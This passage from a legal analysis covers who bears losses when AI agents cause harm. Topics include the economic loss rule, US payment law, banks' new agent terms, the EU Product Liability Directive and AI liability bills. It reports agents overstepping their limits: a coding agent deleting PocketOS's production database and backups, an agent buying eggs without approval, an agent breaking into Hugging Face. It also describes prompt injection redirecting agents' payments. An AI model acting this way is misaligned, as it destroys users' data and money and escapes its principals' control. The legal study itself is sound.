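If a court accepted the rebuilding as repair of damaged property, Hugging Face could try to claim its other response costs as consequences of that damage. The whole claim might then depend on whether reinstalling software on a working machine is a repair. OpenAI would cite *America Online* and argue that the hardware still worked as well as before, and Hugging Face would cite *Ingram Micro*.

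Owners of copied material may have separate claims under copyright and trade-secret law. The economic loss rule does not bar these claims because both laws protect information directly. Copyright infringement does not require intent, but courts require some voluntary act of copying, and OpenAI might argue that it performed none. A trade-secret claim can succeed even if the defendant only had reason to know that it was using improper means to obtain the secret.

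The table omits the $100 million request because it does not measure loss. A court would award Hugging Face its proven costs, which could be far lower. That may be one reason to negotiate rather than sue, and another may be that the two companies are now working together on security.

### PocketOS and an agent that harms its own user

In late April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage their reservations, payments and vehicles. According to the founder, one command from the agent to Railway, the company that hosted the data, deleted both the database and its backups (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* reports that the agent had been working on a task in a test copy of the system and used an access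 token with much broader permissions than the task needed. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted about 30 hours (OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026)).

PocketOS lost far more data than Hugging Face, at least temporarily, but most of the claims Hugging Face could bring would not fit PocketOS's case. PocketOS had put the agent to work on its own systems, so it would struggle to argue that the agent was an intruder. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, PocketOS itself accessed Railway's computers and deleted its own records.

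PocketOS would have to look first to its agreements with Cursor and Railway, including any liability caps and disclaimers. But if data counts as property, PocketOS could also sue in tort, relying on *Saratoga Fishing*, the case about the fishing boat's net and skiff. It could argue that Cursor should have required a person to approve any irreversible deletion. Cursor would reply that PocketOS should not have left such a powerful token where the agent could use it, and a jury might well divide the fault.

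Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and widened its policy of delaying deletions so that customers can reverse them (Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026)). The recovery reduced the loss mostly to the outage. It also makes property damage harder to argue, since Cursor could say that PocketOS only lost the use of its data for a day or so. The car-rental businesses are like the shop in outcome (c). They owned none of the erased equipment, but they had contracts with PocketOS, and some of the erased records may have been theirs.

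### The supplier's losses

In this example, the supplier gave the warehouse company's agent a login to place orders, the agent used it to erase the supplier's database, and no contract covers the damage. If the court treats the erased database as damaged property, the supplier has an ordinary negligence claim against the warehouse company for letting the agent run unsupervised on someone else's system. The supplier can also sue the developer in negligence or product liability, and propose a confirmation step before mass deletions as the safer design.

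Courts award lost profit rather than lost sales, so the supplier would receive less than the full $260,000. If the goods it failed to sell for $200,000 would have cost it $120,000, its lost profit is $80,000. Adding the other $60,000 brings its total damages to $140,000. If a jury decided that the supplier was 25 percent at fault for keeping no backups, courts in most states would reduce the award to $105,000.

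If the court holds that data is not property, the negligence claim probably fails, and the supplier's other claims look weak. Its losses easily exceed the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, but the company had permission to log in and nobody there meant to erase anything. Trespass to chattels fits the harm better, and the supplier could argue that the deletion was a mistaken but deliberate act, like deleting the wrong folder. However, a court would have to attribute the agent's choice to the company, which no leading case has done. New Jersey's test for particularly foreseeable victims might help the supplier, since the company knew exactly whose system its agent was using.

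The supplier therefore has a reasonable negligence claim, but most states have no clear precedent to support it. The supplier would have been much safer if it had required customers to agree, before their agents could log in, to pay for any damage the agents did. Such a term could also cover the $30,000 if the supplier had to compensate the shop. Without one, the supplier would have to persuade a court that this loss was a foreseeable result of damage to its own property.

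## Payments and purchases the user did not authorize

When an agent pays the wrong person or buys the wrong thing, the user usually loses only money, so the economic loss rule keeps most of these disputes out of negligence law. Contract law determines whether the user owes a seller for the purchase, and payment law determines whether the user or the bank bears the loss when money leaves an account. Legislators wrote most of these rules with human helpers and thieves in mind.

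Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a printer for at most $200. The loss can fall on different people at different points:

1. The agent places an order with a retailer. If this forms a contract, the user owes the price even if the agent chose badly.
2. The agent submits the user's card number, or logs in to the user's bank and requests a transfer. Most disputes between users and banks are about whether the user authorized this step.
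3. The bank checks the credentials and approves the payment. If it skips a security check it was supposed to make, it may have to bear the loss.
4. The money reaches the retailer. A card issuer can still reverse the payment, usually at the retailer's expense. Someone who sent a wire or an instant transfer generally needs the recipient's cooperation to get the money back.

### How agent payments go wrong

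An agent can exceed its instructions. In February 2025, a *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without checking with him first.

An agent can also misread its task. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde that tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X. On February 22, 2026, it instead sent everything it held, which the bot reported as about $250,000. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Nobody can reverse a typical cryptocurrency transfer, and no bank handled this one.

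Finally, an attacker can make an agent send money. In March 2025, a hacker got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency, and made it transfer 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. An attacker using prompt injection can do the same without breaking into any system.

A bank may be unable to tell these failures apart, because each looks like a valid login followed by a payment request. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference discussed this problem. The bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper told the agent to do.

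### Whether a purchase binds the user

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual", and section 14 allows such programs to form a contract even if no person knew of the programs' actions. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. UETA's drafters regarded a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, but they also recognized that courts might have to adapt if software became more autonomous.

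A user who dislikes the agent's choice of a $200 printer therefore has to pay for it. A $900 printer is a harder case. If a court treats the agent as a tool, the purchase binds the user just as a typing error might. If it treats the agent like a human assistant, the purchase binds the user only if the agent had actual authority or the user had led the retailer to believe it did (apparent authority). A retailer that receives an ordinary order with valid card details has a good argument for apparent authority, so the user would probably have to pay either way.

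Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel the transaction if the program gave no opportunity to correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This helps a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. It probably doesn't help a user whose own agent types 11, because the user made no error. Most retailers also have a confirmation page, which an agent can click straight through.

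Contract law also lets a party get out of a contract based on a serious mistake if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. A retailer that gets an order for 400 printers to be delivered to a one-bedroom apartment should probably check with the buyer. But if the retailer is using an agent too, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades made by a computer program. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, around 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake, and held that the trades were binding. His state of mind was a useful guide because the program was deterministic,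 meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. The programmer of a language model agent doesn't decide its trades in advance, so his state of mind would be a much poorer guide.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, together with Regulation E, protects consumers when someone takes money electronically from their bank accounts, including with a debit card. It does not cover business accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If a thief uses a lost or stolen card or login, the consumer's liability depends on how quickly the consumer reports it:

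- A consumer who reports the loss within two business days of learning about it pays at most $50.
- A consumer who takes longer pays at most $500.
- A consumer who waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorized transfer has no cap on later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

Suppose a thief takes $600 on the day the consumer discovers the theft and another $300 four business days later, and the consumer calls the bank the following day. The consumer bears $50 of the first transfer and all of the second, for a total of $350. The bank bears the other $550.

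Under Regulation E, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to use it. The official commentary applies this rule to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. If a consumer gives a nephew a bank login to pay a $200 bill and he sends himself $2,000, the consumer bears the whole loss.

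*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to AI agents and calls the division of risk between customers and banks largely settled. That is probably right for an agent that exceeds or misreads its instructions, since it resembles the nephew, but less clearly right for an agent that an attacker controls.

### Credit cards and card-network rules

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, and the networks' zero-liability policies usually reduce it to nothing. But under the Act, a use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama court held that the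 cardholder had to pay because he had voluntarily handed over the card. A user who tells an AI agent to spend no more than $200 is in much the same position if the agent spends $900.

Cardholders may find it more useful to dispute the charge under Regulation Z, which covers goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They normally have 60 days from the statement to do so. This clearly helps if the retailer sends a broken printer or none at all. If the retailer sends the printer the agent ordered, the delivery was as agreed and the dispute should fail. Goodwin expects that some users will dispute such purchases anyway and that merchants will bear the loss in practice. Large merchants may be able to pass this risk to the companies that provide the agents, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

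The card networks have begun to write rules for agents. Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce matching spending controls and keep records. A company that complies will probably avoid network fines, but its users can still sue it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol also creates records of what each participant saw, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), but these records don't establish who should pay for a purchase the user never approved. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that American Express is currently the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect AI purchases.

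### Wires and business payments

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs wires and most bank transfers by businesses. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for payment requests. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound even by a payment it never authorized. The customer can avoid this by proving that the request did not come from anyone it had trusted with payments, or from anyone who gained access through the customer's systems. That is hard to prove when the customer's AI agent sent the request.

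In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves infected a Missouri company's computer, stole an employee's login and wired $440,000 to Cyprus. The bank had offered a system that required two people to approve each wire, but the company had declined it. The Eighth Circuit made the company bear the loss. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), the bank's software flagged a series of fraudulent withdrawals as high-risk, but the bank let them through without telling the customer. The First Circuit held that the bank's security was not commercially reasonable.

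Article 4A covers consumers' wires too, because Regulation E generally excludes them. In 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act can still apply to part of an online wire from a consumer's account, and Citibank appealed.

| How the money moved | Agent exceeds or misreads instructions | Attacker redirects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or transfer from a personal account | User bears the loss until the bank learns that the agent's access has ended | Unsettled: user pays either a capped amount or everything |
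| Consumer credit card | User usually pays, unless the seller failed to deliver as agreed | Probably capped at $50, unless the agent had apparent authority |
| Wire or business transfer | User bears the loss | User bears the loss if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure |

### How US banks responded in autumn 2026

Several large banks first tried to keep outside agents out of customers' accounts. On its third-quarter results call in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase said it would block them until its own protective tools were ready, citing a risk of thousands of "rogue agents". According to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, although customers can share read-only data through approved services. Bank of America limited agents' access to deposits while it worked out who should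 be liable for the payments they make. Chastain (2026), in *Major Banks Restrict AI Agents Amid Fears of Unauthorized Transactions*, also lists Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among the banks restricting access.

The banks also had reason to worry about losing deposits. Albu cites a warning by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that agents could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 percent, while the average US checking account pays 0.1 percent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3 percent on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year. This is a reason to be skeptical when a bank says that only a total ban is safe, though its worries about fraud may still be sincere.

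In November, banks began rewriting their terms to make customers responsible for their agents' actions. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), which covers consumers and small businesses, is especially broad. It makes customers solely responsible for instructions from an outside agent acting for them. Under the agreement, Citi treats these instructions as authorized "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with" the customer's prompts, and has no obligation to investigate.

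The Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) explains that under Citi's separate user agreement, if a login given to an agent reaches another person or agent, Citi also treats what they do as authorized by the customer, unless applicable law provides otherwise. PNC changed its terms on November 18, and Citizens emailed its customers that week, warning them that they were responsible for everything an AI assistant did.

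Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on November 24, treat an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). The bank says it does not monitor agents, even when they act on manipulated inputs. Customers must tell the bank when they revoke an agent's access and keep evidence that they did so. These provisions are "subject to applicable law or regulation". The bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says only that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's own.

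Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for human representatives. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for all actions their representatives took, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this.

By late November, JPMorgan and Bank of America were also warning customers that they could be liable for agents' mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). A bank that bans agents still has reason to write rules for the ones it fails to block, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password can be difficult to distinguish from the customer.

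### Whether Regulation E permits the new terms

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act prohibits agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers. A bank therefore cannot use a contract to redefine an unauthorized transfer as authorized. For personal accounts, a bank's terms apply only as far as they comply with the Act and Regulation E.

They match fairly well when an agent exceeds or misreads its instructions, because the official commentary already makes consumers fully liable for a helper who does this. They match poorly when a login leaks, because the consumer gave it to the agent, not to the thief who stole it. The commentary also says that a consumer's negligence, such as writing a PIN on a card, does not increase their liability, so choosing an insecure agent should not either. A court would probably apply the usual caps to the thief's transfers. The exception for applicable law may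 keep Citi's clause valid, but a customer who reads the clause could easily conclude that reporting the theft is pointless.

Prompt injection is the hardest case because nobody steals the login. The exception for shared access applies when the consumer gave access to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization, so an AI agent does not qualify. A bank could answer that the consumer gave access to the company that runs the agent. This argument works well if the agent runs on a developer's servers, but less well if the consumer runs it at home. The bank could also argue that the agent is the consumer's tool, so the consumer made the transfer.

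The consumer would reply that the attacker made the transfer. If malware on a laptop takes over a banking session and sends money to a thief, the transfer is unauthorized even though the laptop, like the agent, is the consumer's tool. The bank's best response is that the consumer never gave the malware permission to make payments, whereas they did give the agent permission. But the consumer permitted the agent to follow their own instructions, not a stranger's, so the consumer's argument seems somewhat stronger. The Act also helps the consumer by requiring the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized.

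송 reports that no court or regulator appears to have tested how the commentary applies to AI agents, and that no US agency has taken a public position. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation. Regulators had privately welcomed the October restrictions, according to Albu, but the November terms have been less well received. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. Federal law limits what states can demand of national banks, so the banks might challenge any action California takes.

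### Britain and the European Union

European payment law also generally requires a bank to refund a payment the customer did not authorize. The customer's share is at most €50 in the EU and £35 in Britain, unless the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with the card or login. A European bank could argue that giving a password to an unlicensed AI agent was gross negligence. If that argument succeeded, the customer would be liable for the whole loss, so the caps may offer less protection than they appear to.

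The bigger difference is in how payments are approved. Banks in the EU and Britain must generally confirm an online payment with two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint, and must tie the approval to the specific amount and recipient. If an agent tries to spend £900 on a printer that was supposed to cost £200, a user who has to approve "£900 to Office World" on a phone has a chance to notice. The rules have exceptions, including some for small and recurring payments, and they give little protection to a user who approves everything without looking.

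European law also licenses companies that initiate payments from customers' bank accounts, and requires them to carry insurance or a comparable guarantee. If something goes wrong with a payment, the bank refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the licensed company if that company was responsible. If an agent's developer obtained such a license, its users would have a much clearer path to a refund than users in the United States, who may have to sue the developer.

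Since October 2024, Britain has also required banks to reimburse most victims of authorized push payment fraud, in which someone tricks a person into sending money. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and charities for up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. It was written for cases where a person is deceived, but in a prompt injection the attacker deceives only the agent, so a bank might argue that the scheme doesn't apply. The bank would then have trouble explaining why the user should be treated as having authorized the payment.

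Shoppers in the EU and Britain have a simpler remedy for a bad purchase. They can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so a user can return an unwanted printer even if it is exactly what the agent ordered. This right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for specific dates, which are among the things people most want agents to buy. The United States has no general equivalent.

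### Claims against the developer

A human assistant who ignores a spending limit may have to repay the employer. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that an AI agent can't be held legally responsible under existing US law. The user therefore has to seek compensation from the company behind the agent, and under the economic loss rule usually has only a contract claim.

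The contract often gives the user very little protection. Finder compared the published terms of investment companies that offer AI trading, including Robinhood, Public, SoFi and Coinbase, and found that all of them put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood says customers assume all risk for trades made by agents they connect. Securities Investor Protection Corporation coverage replaces up to $500,000 in missing assets when a brokerage fails, but does not cover an unwanted trade at a solvent one.

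Developers of general-purpose AI also cap their liability. OpenAI's US consumer terms, for example, have limited it to the greater of $100 and what the user paid over the previous 12 months. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year and loses $4,000 could recover at most $240 under such a cap, and would first have to show that OpenAI had broken a promise.

A user's claim against the developer is easiest to make when the service let the user set a firm limit and then ignored it. If the user chose a $200 maximum from a menu and the agent spent $900, the developer has a hard time arguing that the product worked as promised. The claim is harder to make when the user's instructions left something unsaid. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight that meets every condition the user listed but has a one-hour connection in which the traveler must clear customs and recheck bags.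 The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. A judge would have to decide what a reasonable user would have expected, with little precedent to go on.

A developer that handles payments itself may have obligations beyond its contract. Regulation E can apply to a company that issues a card or code for accessing a consumer's bank account, even if another institution holds the account. A developer that gives its agent such a code could therefore have to investigate errors and refund unauthorized transfers, much as a bank does. A developer whose agent only types the user's existing password into the bank's website probably avoids these duties, although this method is arguably less safe.

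### The $40,000 payment

In outcome (b), the warehouse company's agent sent a fraudster $40,000 after a prompt injection. Suppose the agent wired the money from the company's business account, using a login the company had given it to pay suppliers. Regulation E doesn't apply, and the company will probably bear the loss under Article 4A because the bank received the request through the agreed security procedure, from a system the company had trusted to make payments.

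The company could shift the loss to its bank by showing that the procedure was not commercially reasonable, as in *Patco*, but not if the company had turned down a better one, such as a second approval for payments above $10,000. Or it could show that the bank ignored a written instruction to pay only suppliers on an approved list. If the fraudster used a real supplier's name with his own account number, the bank that received the money could generally rely on the number unless it knew that the name and number did not match. The company can ask for the wire back, but once the receiving bank has accepted it, the wire can be canceled only if that bank agrees, and by then the fraudster has usually moved the money.

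The company can sue the fraudster if anyone finds him. Its claim against the developer depends on the contract. If the developer promised to screen documents for planted instructions and failed, the $40,000 may count as a direct loss. With liability capped at the $24,000 annual fee, as in the earlier example, the company would recover $24,000 and lose $16,000. If the developer made no such promise, the company loses the full $40,000, unless its insurance covers payments its software makes because of fraud. If the company owed the $40,000 to a real supplier, it generally still has to pay that supplier.

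Suppose the same trick gets a consumer's agent to send $40,000 from a personal account by ordinary bank transfer. If a court decides that the consumer authorized the agent's payments by giving it access, the consumer loses $40,000. If it decides that the fraudster made the transfer, a consumer who reports it within two business days loses at most $50, and the bank bears the rest. The consumer might owe nothing, because the $50 and $500 tiers apply to lost or stolen cards and logins, and the fraudster never had either.

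If the consumer's agent had used a wire, Article 4A would probably apply and the consumer would be in nearly the same position as the company. With a credit card, the consumer could argue that the fraudster had no authority to use it, or dispute the charge if the fraudster had promised goods that never came. Kiplinger passes on the advice to give the agent a separate account with only a small balance, a precaution that works whatever a court decides. An agent with access to $500 can't send a fraudster $40,000, provided the account has no overdraft or link to the user's savings.

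## How statutes and bills draw the line between physical and financial harm

Judges who want to compensate a purely financial loss have to find an exception to the economic loss rule, but a legislature can simply include such losses in a statute's definition of harm. Payment laws already protect consumers against some financial losses, and computer-access statutes cover the cost of restoring data. Most newer laws that deal with AI either keep the traditional distinction between physical and financial harm or apply only to disasters. A US Senate bill would remove the distinction, at least for individuals, but it has not left committee.

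### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Software now counts as a product. According to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, the directive covers AI systems and software supplied as an online service, but not open-source software developed and shared noncommercially. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The argument in *Garcia* about whether an app is a product would therefore hardly arise in Europe.

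Only natural persons can claim, so companies are out. The European Parliament lists three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, with exceptions for the defective product itself and for property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the victim uses the data for professional purposes.

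Victims can recover lost income and other financial losses that follow from one of these harms. The directive does not impose liability for pure economic loss, but victims can still rely on any national law that does.

The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It would not cover the van the warehouse robot crushed if the courier used it only for deliveries, but it would if the courier also drove it on family vacations. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, applied the same rule to data. The final version excludes data with any professional use, because legislators feared too many lawsuits. A courier whose laptop an agent wiped could claim for family photos but not for a customer list, even if the courier also used the list to send Christmas cards.

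The Commission wanted victims to recover the cost of restoring deleted data, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The final directive adds that someone who can restore the data from a backup for free has not suffered a loss. None of this would help PocketOS or Hugging Face, because they are companies with business data.

Victims can sue the manufacturer and the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also sue the importer. A deployer is not liable under the directive merely for using the product, so an injured visitor would have to sue the warehouse company under national negligence law. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit what they owe victims under the directive. The directive also abolishes the rule that made victims bear the first €500 of property damage.

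### Presumptions of defect and causation

The directive also makes defect and causation easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence.
- The product violates mandatory safety rules that were supposed to prevent this kind of harm.
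- An obvious malfunction in reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must presume causation too. In technically complex cases, a claimant who still faces excessive difficulty in proving defect or causation after disclosure need only show that the missing element is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

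Suppose a warehouse robot in Belgium suddenly swerves onto a marked walkway and hits a visitor, and nobody can explain why. An American jury might infer a defect under the malfunction doctrine, while a Belgian court applying the directive would have to presume one unless the developer proved otherwise. If a prompt injection caused the swerve, the attacker's involvement would not reduce what the developer owes the visitor, as long as a defect such as weak security also contributed.

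Developers have a defense if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer might raise this defense after an agent behaves in a way nobody has seen before, but it should be hard to establish, since developers have known for years that agents sometimes ignore instructions, even if they can't predict how.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025, but governments often miss these deadlines. A delay would hurt victims because a person generally can't sue a private company under a directive that their country hasn't yet written into law, though national courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. The old rules continue to apply to products already on the market, and lawyers disagreed about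 whether those rules covered software. A substantial update to an older agent may bring it under the new rules.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. To use the presumption, a claimant would have had to show that the defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent such harm, that this probably influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage. Companies as well as individuals could have relied on it.

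The proposal left the definition of harm to national law, so it would have helped people with purely financial losses more in some countries than in others. French law makes people liable for damage caused by their fault and has no general exclusion for pure economic loss. Germany's main negligence provision protects listed interests such as life, health and property, but not a person's wealth in general. The shop could perhaps have used the presumption in Lyon, but in Munich it would usually have had no claim to apply it to.

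The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Incidents involving agents have since revived interest in AI liability legislation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (October 2026) discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. One gap is harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive covers only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, and the OpenAI research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in was probably neither. A fault-based directive could have applied to it.

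### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would eliminate the physical-injury threshold and cover pure economic loss. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury" alongside physical injury, damage to property other than the AI system, and some kinds of psychological harm.

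Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product," which would make it hard for a developer to argue that an agent's surprising conduct was not part of its design. A court could also infer a defect from a malfunction, much as the 1998 Restatement allows.

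The bill is inconsistent about whether businesses can sue. Its findings mention harm to small businesses, its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer," and its definition of a claimant includes corporations. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Read literally, the bill would let a sole proprietor sue over a week of lost sales, but an incorporated shop could not. The sponsors may not have intended this, but a court would have to deal with the text as written, so this should be the first fix if the bill advances.

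Deployers would face much less liability under the bill. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. State law would still govern cases where a deployer was merely careless.

The bill would also bar developers from using terms that "unreasonably" limit their liability for these harms, whether under the bill or under state law. The user who lost $4,000 through an AI service could recover at most $240 under its terms. If a defective design caused the loss, the user could sue for the full amount and ask the court to disregard the cap. The warehouse company could also challenge its $24,000 cap in a state-law claim, even though it apparently could not sue under the bill.

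The bill defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that uses almost any computational method to make or facilitate decisions, so CrowdStrike's Falcon would probably qualify. The bill would also apply to past harm if the claimant sued within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. It might give Delta's passengers a claim after all, because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state law but not a later federal statute.

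The main limit on such claims would be proximate cause, which requires a sufficiently close connection between the defect and the harm. Judges who share Cardozo's fear of indeterminate liability could use it to reject claims by people far down the chain. That would restore much of the stranger rule, but with less certainty about where it applies.

The bill tracker wtfvote.us shows no action on the AI LEAD Act since the day Durbin introduced it, when the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

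### The SAFE AI Act and other federal proposals

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published in outline on November 19, 2026, is mainly about preventing harm. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier labs, impose civil penalties for violations, and let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

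That liability provision seems well suited to Hugging Face, which would struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. It may not help PocketOS, whose own agent deleted its database. Whether the provision covers pure economic loss depends on how the sponsors define harm, and they were still seeking comments on the text when they released the outline. If the final version covers financial loss, Hugging Face could claim the cost of its outside investigators and replacement credentials. If it covers only injury and property damage, the company would again have to argue that rebuilding a compromised machine is a repair.

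Several other proposals could affect the line:

- Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hacking often causes financial loss without damaging anything tangible.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a way for people harmed by AI to seek damages.
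- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains. Financial loss is often foreseeable, so a court would have to decide whether "harm" includes it.
- Senator Mark Warner wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, meaning people such as trustees who must put someone else's interests first (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). A fiduciary duty is a standard example of a special relationship, so this could give users a way around the economic loss rule. Third parties would gain nothing from it.

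Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules, but that experts doubt existing US law covers rogue agents. This doubt is especially serious for financial harm, because lawsuits can't do much about losses nobody can sue for.

### California's AB 316

AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. It does not define harm, so it applies to financial loss as well as physical injury.

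However, it does not create a right to compensation. The shop would still lose in California, because the warehouse company could argue that it owed the shop no duty of care and would not need the autonomy defense. The law also expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can't use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did. In some cases, courts will have to distinguish between two very similar arguments.

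### Thresholds for catastrophic harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the AI, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

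SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, so it probably covers data, a question that negligence law leaves open. It excludes losses in the value of company shares. Few incidents would reach its $1 billion threshold. If each victim spent $60,000 rebuilding its records, as the supplier did, an agent would have to wipe about 16,700 databases. Delta's claimed losses of $500 million would not be enough even if they all counted as property damage.

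The reporting rules return to a more traditional line between physical and financial harm. Among other things, a developer must report a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. This rule does not apply if a model escapes and causes only financial loss, though another might. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would fall outside this rule because it injured nobody.

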